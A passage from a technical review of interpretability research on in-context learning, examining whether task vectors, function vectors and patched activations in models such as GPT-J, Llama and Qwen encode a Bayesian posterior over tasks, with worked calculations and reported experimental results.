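The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. But Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token, so these runs can't show whether an edited belief persists from one token to the next.

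Vector arithmetic gave a less expected result. To build a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues computed

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

In GPT-J, this sum produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted in the usual way and 32% for ten examples. The sum can't be a mixture of tasks, because it gives copying the first item a weight of −1, and probabilities can't be negative. It makes more sense if the task latent has two parts, one for which item to pick and one for what to do with it, much as the Stanford AI Lab post suggested for concepts in general. The arithmetic often failed. Accuracy was 7% for antonyms of the last item, compared with 25% with examples, and 6% for French translations, compared with 45% with examples.

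### Separating the rule from the wording

A prompt can also specify how to word the answer. If its examples label true statements "cat" and false ones "dog", the model has to judge whether a new statement is true and give the matching label. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) tests whether models do this in two stages, first forming an answer and then expressing it in the examples' labels.

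The experiment paired a prompt that used the labels "true" and "false" with one that used "cat" and "dog", each with a different test item. In the chosen pairs, the model answered "true" in the first run and "dog" in the second. The last-token state from the first run was then patched into the second. If that state carries an answer that isn't yet in words, the second run should now output "cat", which neither run produced on its own.

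In Gemma-7B, patching at layers up to 17 rarely changed the answer from "dog". At layers 18 to 20, at least 70% of the outputs became "cat" in nearly all settings, and from layer 21 the output was increasingly "true", the word from the first run. Tao and colleagues found the same sequence in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, but in topic classification with more than two classes the patched models sometimes produced near-synonyms of the original labels, such as "science" for "sci/tech".

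The patched state might have carried only a description of the test item, which later layers then used to work out the answer. To check this, Tao and colleagues relabelled the examples in the first prompt to demonstrate a different task, such as sorting texts by domain. The second prompt kept the original task, so only the patched state could supply the new task's answer. In all settings but one, the share of outputs matching that answer rose above the 50% expected by chance. The evidence is weaker here because the layers where the patch worked varied between tasks and the models needed written instructions to do these tasks well.

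These results qualify the claim that the model largely ignores the examples after a patch. Later layers must have used the examples, because the words "cat" and "dog" appeared nowhere else. The results also show why the dummy query is important. A state taken from a real query at layer 18 may contain that query's answer. Moving that answer changes only one output, whereas an edit to the posterior over tasks should change the answer to every query.

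### Why the vector works better for some tasks

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, asked why some task vectors work much better than others. They first trained a small transformer on regression problems in which the output depended on only 4 of 16 inputs, always one of four fixed groups. Partway through training, its middle-layer states separated the first group from the other three, which still overlapped. At that point, patching in another group's average state raised the error if the patch was between the first group and one of the others, but not if it was between two of the overlapping groups. Once training had separated all four groups, every patch from a wrong group raised the error and every patch from the right one lowered it.

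In pretrained models, this separation can be measured with a score called task decodability. The score uses last-token states from 100 prompts per task. A majority vote among each state's ten nearest neighbours predicts its task, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher decodability tended to have higher accuracy, both in finding the first word of a given part of speech and in applying an unnamed logical operator to binary numbers. Patching in the average state for the right task raised accuracy by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks such as AND and OR, but only by about 2% for overlapping ones such as XOR.

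Han and colleagues then changed how well the task could be decoded. They did this by training only the first ten or only the last ten layers on the tasks, and by using prompts meant to make the task easier to infer.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy (%) | Binary operators: decodability | Binary operators: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
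| First ten layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Training the early layers helped most, which fits the idea that they identify the task and later layers carry it out. But decodability and accuracy are less closely linked than the correlation suggests. Training the last layers raised accuracy on the binary operators by 40 points without changing decodability. With prompting, decodability for parts of speech was nearly perfect, but accuracy was only 34.4%. A model can identify a task without being able to do it, which in Bayesian terms means that the posterior may be right while the task's own prediction, $p(y\mid z,C)$, is poor.

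Decodability doesn't measure the posterior either, because two clusters of states can be perfectly separate whether the model gives the likelier task a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

### A belief or a piece of evidence

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a task vector is more like one very good example than a belief about the task. The paper conjectures that the vector acts as a single example formed by a weighted sum of the original ones.

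Their argument starts from a simplified transformer without the softmax in its attention, trained on regression problems $y=Wx$ in which the matrix $W$ is the task. One layer of attention in such a model can estimate the matrix from the examples as

$$\hat W\propto\sum_i y_i x_i^\top .$$

Each term maps every input to a multiple of a single output, $y_i$, so it has rank one, but a sum of several terms can have a higher rank. If a task vector replaces the examples with one combined pair, $\bar x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$ and $\bar y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$, the estimate becomes $\bar y\,\bar x^\top$. This has rank one no matter how many examples are combined, so the vector should fail on tasks that need a higher rank.

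Swapping letter case is such a task. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1). The examples a → A and A → a together give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns each letter into the other. Adding the examples first gives a single pair with input (1, 1) and output (1, 1), and the matrix

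$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This maps "a" to (1, 1), an even mixture of "a" and "A". The pair still identifies the letter but no longer its case.

This failure is general, because a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose the matrix maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. All its outputs lie along one direction, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

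Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-7B with tasks that combined a mapping and its inverse, so the model had to infer from each input which of the two to apply. The table shows accuracy on four of these tasks.

| Task | One direction: examples | One direction: vector | Both directions: examples | Both directions: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
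| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

On letter case, the model with the vector usually gave the right letter but got its case right only about half the time. The two exceptions were copying (0.98) and antonyms. The argument allows both, though it allows antonyms only if opposite words have roughly opposite vectors. Some other combined tasks are weaker evidence because the model struggled with them even when it had examples. For instance, its accuracy on translation between English and French in both directions was only 0.54.

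Bayesian inference could also explain the result of about 50%. If the model treats uppercase and lowercase conversion as separate tasks and the prompt contains equal numbers of examples of each, its posterior could settle at one half for each task. A vector that encoded these weights would produce the right case half the time. But with the examples in the prompt, the model got every letter right, so it must have used information missing from the vector. Whichever account is correct, the last-token state doesn't contain everything the model infers about these tasks.

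The coins show how a belief differs from a piece of evidence. Ten tosses with eight heads give log odds of 5.34 in favour of coin A and a predicted chance of heads of 0.80. A single "average toss", eight tenths of a head and two tenths of a tail, carries a tenth of that evidence and gives a prediction of 0.62. So if a task vector were a plain average of the examples, the model should be much less certain with the vector than with the examples themselves. But the weights $\beta_i$ don't have to sum to one, and a combined example ten times as strong would also give 0.80. The model's confidence alone therefore can't show whether the vector is a belief or a combined example.

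Accuracy doesn't settle the question either. In the simplified transformers, a task vector performed much like one real example. In Llama-13B, the vector alone did about as well as one example on factual tasks (69% against 70%) but far better on linguistic ones (85% against 56%). If the vector acts as an example, it is a better one than a typical pair from the prompt. When Dong and colleagues combined the vector with four real examples on the two-way tasks, accuracy rose from 51% with the vector alone to 70%, but the four examples without the vector gave 67%. If the vector encoded a complete belief about the task, adding the examples should have improved accuracy less, and adding the vector to the examples should have improved it more.

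In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that fixed vectors also fail on tasks where the answer depends on the whole input sequence. In Qwen3-8B, the patch from Hendel and colleagues reached 94.5% on converting text to uppercase but 9.4% on reversing a sequence. On reversal, a function vector reached 21.1% and eight in-context examples gave 67.2%.

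Xiong and colleagues replace the fixed vector with an operation that depends on the query. For any attention head, the output with examples in the prompt is exactly

$$u=w\,u'+b,$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output without the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that doesn't go to the examples, and $b$ is what it takes from them. They average $w$ and $b$ over several queries and apply them to new queries at every layer. Because $w$ multiplies the new query's own $u'$, the size of the change varies from query to query. On reversal this reached 60.2%.

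Much of the improvement comes from editing more positions. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the operation reached 39.1% on reversal, but only 8.6% when Xiong and colleagues didn't edit the tokens of the input sequence. The failure on reversal may therefore have nothing to do with rank. Some of what the model learns from the examples acts at positions that a patch at the last token doesn't edit.

### Comparing whole distributions

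Most of this work judges a task vector by accuracy. For example, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when using it gives nearly the same accuracy as prompting with examples, and better accuracy than the query alone. Accuracy is a weak test of Bayesian inference because it depends only on the model's top answer, and many distributions have the same top answer.

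Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the full output distributions instead. If $P_{\text{icl}}$ is the model's distribution over the possible labels with examples in the prompt and $P_{\text{tv}}$ its distribution with the vector, their measure is

$$d_{\text{NTP}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot\mid x,S)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\big)\right],$$

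the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over queries. Suppose the examples lead a model to give two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the vector leads it to give them 0.99 and 0.01. Both versions choose the first label, so their accuracy is the same, but the divergence is 0.78. The second distribution is what one would expect if the vector made the model pick one task and discard its uncertainty.

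Across four classification datasets and two models, Kwon and colleagues found that vectors with a smaller divergence usually had higher accuracy, with most correlations above 0.6 in magnitude. The older methods fell well short of prompting with examples. Averaged over eight datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% without examples, 66.8% with a function vector, 70.8% with a patched task vector, and 82.7% with 30 examples.

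They then built a vector to reduce the divergence. It is a linear function of the query's final hidden state without examples, fitted by regression to predict how that state changes when the examples are present. It raised accuracy to 75.5% and had the smallest divergence on all eight datasets. The vector is useful for saving computation, but it reveals little about any belief the model may hold. It depends on the query and enters after the last layer, where only the final map to the output remains, so it edits the answer directly. A close match shows that a linear map can imitate the effect of the examples, however the model's layers produced that effect.

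Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give another reason not to treat a close match to a working model's hidden states as an explanation of how a model represents the task. They trained small transformers on regression and tested them on prompts longer than any in training, where in-context learning breaks down. They used gradient descent to learn a weight for every attention head, whereas a function vector sums a few heads equally. On linear regression, the learned weights reduced the divergence between the model's final hidden states and those of a working model from 1.10 to 0.30, while a function vector reduced it to 0.65. On functions computed by a small neural network, the function vector raised the divergence from 0.10 to 0.22. The learned weights showed no pattern that would explain how the model represents the task.

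Comparison with ordinary in-context learning is also limited because the reference is the model's own behavior when given examples, which may or may not match the posterior predictive. A vector could have zero divergence from this reference while reproducing the model's departures from Bayes' rule.

### What a full replacement can test

Fully replacing the task vector moves the weight on one task to about 1, where averaging over tasks and selecting a single task give the same output. Full replacement therefore can't test whether each task affects the output in proportion to its weight. That test would need intermediate weights, for instance from blending two task vectors.

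Specificity is easiest to test when only the new task contributes to the output. If the patch changes only the inferred task, the model should apply the new task's rule to every input, with the same probabilities as when it infers the task from examples. Accuracy after patching comes fairly close to accuracy with examples on short tasks with one-token answers, but falls well short on two-way mappings and on reversing sequences. Divergences measured on classification tasks show that the probabilities differ too. These failures don't rule out a posterior over tasks, since a patch at one token may transfer only part of it.

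The researchers didn't properly test additivity or updating in these experiments. They didn't compare log odds across prompts with different amounts of evidence, and Hendel and colleagues patched the last token before the answer, so no evidence came after the edit.

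## Mixed prompts, blended vectors and the contribution of each example

Partial changes give a finer test than replacing a whole task vector. An experimenter can gradually vary both the evidence, by changing how many examples in a prompt come from each task, and the internal state, by blending two tasks' vectors in different proportions. If the task vector encodes the posterior over tasks, a blend should change the output in the same way as a prompt that produces the same posterior.

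### Prompts that mix several tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, put examples of several tasks into one prompt. In one version the examples were sums of two-digit numbers, with the answers in digits, English, French or Spanish. The prompt contained 20 examples of each kind in random order and ended with an unanswered sum, such as 91 + 83. They computed the probability that the model would produce the complete answer in each of the four forms.

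On this set of tasks and each of three others, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. For one prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the sum in digits a probability of 0.52 and each of the three spelled-out answers between 0.11 and 0.22. Because these figures come from a single prompt, the split isn't an average over prompts on which the model picked different tasks.

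After a model produces the first token of its answer, it usually sticks to one task. A Bayesian predictor would do the same, since only the Spanish answer begins with "ciento". Xiong, Cai and colleagues, however, treat this behavior as a practical obstacle.

In effect, they describe the output as the posterior predictive, although they call this an over-simplification. Prompts with equal numbers of examples are a poor test of this description. When every task has 20 examples, the evidence cancels out, so even a predictor that assumes a single task generated the whole prompt still gives weight to several tasks. Llama's preference for digits could be its prior.

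Unequal mixtures are more informative than equal ones. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, on eight tasks, each of which was to return the character at a particular position in a string of eight different characters. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then gave the model prompts that mixed examples of the second-character and sixth-character tasks in varying proportions. The model's probabilities for the two answers followed the proportions of the examples, and each was roughly 0.5 when the mixture was even. A second model, which learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 to its input, behaved similarly when a prompt mixed "add 2" with "add 6".

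This is frequency matching, in which the probability of a task's answer equals that task's share of the examples. Bayesian averaging also predicts answer probabilities proportional to task weights, but Bayes' rule doesn't generally set those weights equal to the tasks' shares of the examples.

### What a single-task posterior predicts

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how far apart the two can be. Xie and colleagues assume that one concept governs every example in a prompt. Suppose that a predictor makes the same assumption about tasks A and B, considers them equally likely beforehand, and expects 1% of the answers to be wrong, with each wrong answer matching the other task. An example of A is then 0.99/0.01 = 99 times as likely under A as under B. With 21 examples of A and 19 of B, all but two cancel, which leaves odds of

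$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^{21-19}=99^2=9801$$

to 1 in favor of A. The predictor should give A's answer a probability of 0.99, although A supplied barely more than half of the examples. As the share of A examples passes one half, the prediction should jump from 0.01 to 0.99.

A higher error rate doesn't produce proportionality either. With an assumed error rate of 25%, each example multiplies the odds by only 3, so 21 examples against 19 give odds of 9:1. The predicted probability of A's answer is then 0.70, still far above 0.52.

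Proportionality does follow if the latent variable is instead the prompt's unknown mixing ratio, with each example's task drawn independently according to that ratio. If every ratio is equally likely beforehand, and $n_A$ of $n$ examples come from A, the probability that the next one comes from A is $(n_A+1)/(n+2)$. This is the die formula with two faces instead of six. The table compares the two predictors on a prompt of 40 examples.

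| Examples of A and B | Probability of A's answer, one task for the whole prompt | Probability of A's answer, unknown mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 19 and 21 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 and 19 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

So a proportional response is compatible with Bayesian inference about a mixing ratio, but not with Bayesian inference about which single task generated the prompt or with hard selection, both of which predict a jump. A predictor that assumes one task but has to learn the error rate from the prompt would also respond roughly in proportion, because the error rate here is equivalent to a mixing ratio.

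The two latent variables also differ in how much each added example changes the log odds. With a single task, every example of A adds ln 99 = 4.6. With a mixing ratio, the first example of A raises the odds that the next example comes from A from 1:1 to 2:1, which adds 0.69 to the log odds. After 20 examples of each task, another example of A adds only 0.05.

Pretrained models also seem to follow the proportions of tasks in the prompt. Xiong, Cai and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models prompts with 60 examples of six operations on a two-digit number, such as doubling it or adding one. The tasks had equal shares in one mixture, a single task had half the examples in another, and the shares alternated between 0.25 and 0.083 in the third. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities for the six answers from the tasks' shares of the examples. A single-task posterior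 with equal priors would give a divergence of about 0 for the uniform mixture, 0.69 for the one with a majority task and 0.29 for the alternating one. The measured divergences were instead similar across the three mixtures, and small for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

A pretrained language model could reasonably infer a mixing ratio, because ordinary text contains many lists whose items follow several patterns. The small GPT-2 has much less reason to do so. None of its training prompts mixed tasks or contained a wrong answer, so the ratio was always 0 or 1. A prompt with one second-character example and one sixth-character example has probability zero under every task the model trained on, which leaves the posterior undefined under Bayes' rule. Since such prompts never occurred in training, the training loss didn't constrain the model's response to them. The result therefore can't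 refute the claim that the model is Bayesian on prompts like those it trained on. It does suggest that the mechanism behaves more like an average over examples than a product of likelihoods.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues prove that a transformer can work by averaging. Their seven-layer construction applies each known task to every example, marks the examples whose answers match, and averages the marks to get the share $p$ of examples that fit the task. It then multiplies the task's answer to the new query by

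$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1-2p}},$$

which they use as an approximation to $p$. The approximation is rather loose, since the factor rises only from 0.27 to 0.73 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, but they note that a more accurate version is possible. The construction never computes a likelihood or a posterior. It doesn't show that trained models work this way, only that a network can have separate weights for several tasks and still obtain them by counting.

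### Blending two task vectors

Xiong, Cai and colleagues then looked for the mixture inside Llama-3 8B. They extracted task vectors with Hendel and colleagues' method and projected them onto the two directions that best separated three tasks. Vectors from mixed prompts fell between the individual tasks' vectors, at positions that reflected the proportion of examples from each task. When a prompt contained only two of the tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between those two tasks' vectors.

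To test whether such a state produces the mixed output, they built blends by hand:

$$V_\lambda=\lambda V_1+(1-\lambda)V_2 .$$

Researchers patched each blend of two task vectors into 100 prompts that contained only a query. One pair of tasks was to copy the first or the second of two items, and another was to translate a number into German or Italian. As the blending weight λ varied, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers, so blending the vectors is enough to produce a mixed output.

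But compared with mixed prompts, the blends led the model to give more probability to irrelevant outputs, and the answers' probabilities depended less linearly on λ. For the German–Italian pair, irrelevant outputs together received a large share of the probability, although the two correct translations usually remained the two most likely answers.

The later layers may partly average logits instead of probabilities. Suppose each task gives its own answer a probability of about 0.99, the other task's answer 0.0001, and all irrelevant outputs together 0.01, distributed in the same way for both tasks. As in the earlier example with three outcomes, an even average of the logits favors outputs with similar probabilities under both tasks. Here it would raise the total probability of the irrelevant outputs from 0.01 to about 0.33. Averaging logits would also make the response to λ S-shaped, because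 the log odds between the two answers would change linearly with λ.

Other causes are also possible. The blends entered at layer 14 of 32 for copying and layer 19 for translation, so many nonlinear layers came after the edit. A bare query also lacks the examples that show the expected form of an answer, so even an unblended vector can leave probability on irrelevant outputs. Xiong, Cai and colleagues leave the explanation open. Telling these causes apart requires scoring blends against a known posterior, which is easier to arrange in small transformers.

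### The vector as a sum over examples

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model itself combines its examples by finding each example's contribution to the function vector of a single prompt. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and did their main analysis on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

They isolated an example by masking attention, so that the last token could read only that example and the query. The sum of the function-vector heads' outputs under this mask is the example's own vector, $v_i$. They then fitted weights $w_i$ by least squares so that

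$$v_{\text{FV}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iv_i,$$

where $v_{\text{FV}}$ is the function vector of the whole prompt. The same weights had to work for every prompt in a batch, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and not to a particular example.

The rebuilt vectors closely matched the actual ones. Their mean cosine similarity was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875. One fixed set of weights was not guaranteed to work for all prompts, even though an attention head's output is always a weighted average of the vectors it reads. The head recomputes its attention for each prompt, and masking the other examples could change what the remaining one contributes.

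The result is less striking when compared with a baseline. When Wang and colleagues matched each prompt's function vector with example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ often 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share, and a smaller part comes from the particular examples. Shuffling the coordinates of the example vectors brought both scores close to zero.

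They also tested the rebuilt vector by adding it to prompts that contained only a query and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of the actual function vector. With three or five examples, the rebuilt vector recovered most of the effect. In a preliminary check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two models, its accuracy was between 82% and 112% of the actual vector's, though $R^2$ fell as low as 0.69.

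The injection test gives little information about how strongly a prompt supports a task, because Wang and colleagues tried many injection strengths for each vector and kept the best accuracy. This discards the vector's length, which is one place where the model could store the amount of evidence.

Averaging also differs from Bayes' rule in that it ignores the amount of evidence. For the coin tosses heads, heads, tails, the log-likelihood ratios add up to 0.71 in favor of coin A, and their average is 0.24. After 20 heads and 10 tails, the sum is 7.1 but the average is still 0.24. Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the examples computes an average. To recover the posterior, some other part of the network would have to supply the number of examples. Something like this happened in Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers, where one direction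 encoded which way the evidence pointed and the count entered later.

Averaging would explain the results on mixed prompts. If 30% of the examples come from task A, and each example contributes its task's vector with equal weight, the result is the blend with λ = 0.3. Wang and colleagues suggest this connection, though they didn't run mixed prompts. Averaging would also explain why training never required the small GPT-2 to learn a product of likelihoods. In its training data, one example was enough to identify the task with certainty, and the rest added no information about it. An average does as well as exact Bayesian inference on such prompts, and the two methods differ only when the examples indicate different tasks.

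### Clear and ambiguous examples

Examples can also differ in how much they reveal about the task. The pair "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. Pairs like "let → let" should leave a Bayesian predictor's odds between these two tasks unchanged, however many appear, just as France → Paris couldn't separate capitals from largest cities.

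This requirement is hard for an averaging mechanism to meet. An uninformative example adds zero to a sum of log-likelihood ratios, but it dilutes an average unless the heads give it no attention.

Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. Besides past tenses, the tasks were converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones (some are the same in both), translating English to Japanese (some answers are also correct Chinese), translating English to French ("menu" stays "menu"), and capitalizing words ("Jupiter" already has its capital). They ran each prompt through the intact model and through a version in which the examples couldn't attend to one another or to the query.

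The table shows the fitted weights for three tasks, from five-example prompts given to the smallest Gemma model. In the ambiguous prompts, the second and fourth examples were always the clear ones.

| Task | Examples isolated from one another | Intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital (all clear) | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Past tense (ambiguous) | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |
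| Capitalization (ambiguous) | 0.14, 0.30, 0.18, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.51, −0.00, 0.48, −0.09 |

In the intact model, the ambiguous examples in third and fifth place contribute almost nothing to past tense and capitalization, as Bayes' rule requires. The ambiguous example in first place should also contribute almost nothing, but it keeps a weight of about 0.2. Attention shows a similar but weaker pattern. On past-tense prompts with three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones, the clear examples received 32% of the heads' attention to examples when the examples were isolated, barely more than an equal share of 30%. In the intact model they received 61%.

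So the model picks out the informative examples largely by comparing them with one another. To see how, Wang and colleagues intervened on the keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each position receives. When they gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones from other prompts, the preference for clear examples disappeared. They also separated the heads' attention pattern from the content the heads read, taking each from either the intact model or the version with isolated examples. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement, the intact model's attention pattern raised the function vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146, while its content did so in only 56.

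These results are evidence against the idea that the function-vector heads only compare the query with similar examples and copy their answers. Wang and colleagues computed the last token's attention query vector from altered prompts. Replacing the examples with those of an unrelated task shifted attention from clear to ambiguous examples, while replacing the prompt's query mostly reduced attention to all examples. Capitalization was an exception, because the prompt's query helped to identify the clear examples.

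An exploratory experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the model does something less exact than weighing likelihoods under competing tasks. They replaced the examples with ones that didn't demonstrate the task, such as pairs that repeated each input, and used these to direct attention in the original prompt. The resulting function vectors often worked about as well as before. Words of the right kind may be enough to guide the attention heads, even when the pairs follow the wrong rule.

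Wang and colleagues also analyze a simplified transformer with two tasks and no errors in the examples. They argue that, in any optimal solution that beats chance, all clear examples of a task produce the same vector, and ambiguous examples get less attention whenever a clear one is present. This matches the experiments fairly well. But in this setting, as in the small GPT-2's training data, one clear example is enough to identify the task, so the theorem doesn't cover prompts where a model has to weigh 21 examples of one task against 19 of another.

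### Recent examples and the order of the evidence

An example's position in the prompt shouldn't matter if the examples are independent given the task. The weight on each task then depends on a product with one likelihood per example, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* proves that the resulting predictions are the same for every order. It also notes that this can fail when the examples aren't independent given the task, since their order may then carry information.

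The function-vector heads are sensitive to an example's position. With the examples isolated, the weights for the capitals task rose steadily from 0.16 for the first example to 0.31 for the last. Attention also favored recent examples. Equal attention would give an average position of 5.5 in a prompt of ten examples, but on clear tasks the average was between 5.9 and 6.1. In the intact model it was mostly close to 5.5, with a maximum of 5.9, so letting the examples attend to one another removes much of the bias. Some bias remained in shorter prompts; with three examples, the average position was 2.1 to 2.2 instead of 2.

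Equal attention on average doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions ignore order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the predictions with a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. For observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ it requires

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation has to equal the forecast for any later one.

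In the two-coin example, the predicted chance of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.635. If the predictor generates the next toss itself, the chance rises to 0.722 after a head and falls to 0.484 after a tail. The average is 0.635 × 0.722 + 0.365 × 0.484 = 0.635, the same as before. A predictor can't learn about the coin from tosses it generated, so on average they shouldn't change its forecast. If the forecast drifts as the model continues its own sequence, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

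By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor treats observations as exchangeable if and only if it is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a latent variable that makes them independent. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that fails the test by violating this property can't be doing this kind of inference. It could still be doing Bayesian inference about a process in which order matters, such as flips of a coin whose bias drifts.

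Falck and colleagues had language models continue sequences of simulated data. When the models saw 50 binary observations and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. On normally distributed numbers, all the models they reported except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the reference on invented patient records written as text. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with additional data than Bayes' rule implies.

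Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That is right for exact inference on exchangeable data, but the failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against approximate inference because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They also suggest that instruction tuning, additional training to follow instructions, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3.

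### How much order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but ask how much they harm the forecasts. They measure harm by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over orders. Then

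$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\text{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^g)=D_{\text{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

The left side is the extra loss from using one arbitrary order. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging over orders, and $J$ is the additional loss from not averaging.

The extra loss was mostly small. After 256 random binary symbols, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. (Both figures include a small correction that keeps any symbol's probability from reaching zero.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.0023. On questions that came with several passages of evidence, averaging over orders lowered the same model's loss by more, 0.104 per token.

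Log loss can be low even when the order of the examples affects the predictions, though. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5 and a model gives 0.4 for one order and 0.6 for another. The average is exactly right, and using a single order adds only 0.03 bits to the expected loss, even though reordering moved the prediction by 20 percentage points. A low loss shows that the forecasts are useful, but not that the model ignores order when it combines examples.

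Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with frequency matching. A predictor that uses raw frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. The advantage nearly vanished and wasn't consistent when the comparison was with a count that starts at one for each symbol. This is unsurprising because such a count can itself be the exact Bayesian answer, as it was for the die.

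An edit to Qwen2.5-7B's activations supports the idea that the model uses a count. Chlon and colleagues identified part of the activations with the counts and patched it from one binary sequence into another. At layer 24, this restored 88% of the difference between the two symbols' logits, while patching random parts of the same size restored none. But layer 24 is near the end of the 28-layer model, so the patch may have transferred the prediction itself along with the count.

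The order effects come largely from the way transformers encode position. Chlon and colleagues kept the tokens and weights of Qwen2.5-7B fixed and restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example. On the Bayesian prediction task, the variance of the predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, while the loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. Adding a random offset to each example's positions didn't reduce the variance. In a task where the first example was the relevant one, restarting the numbers raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because that task depends on the order of the examples.

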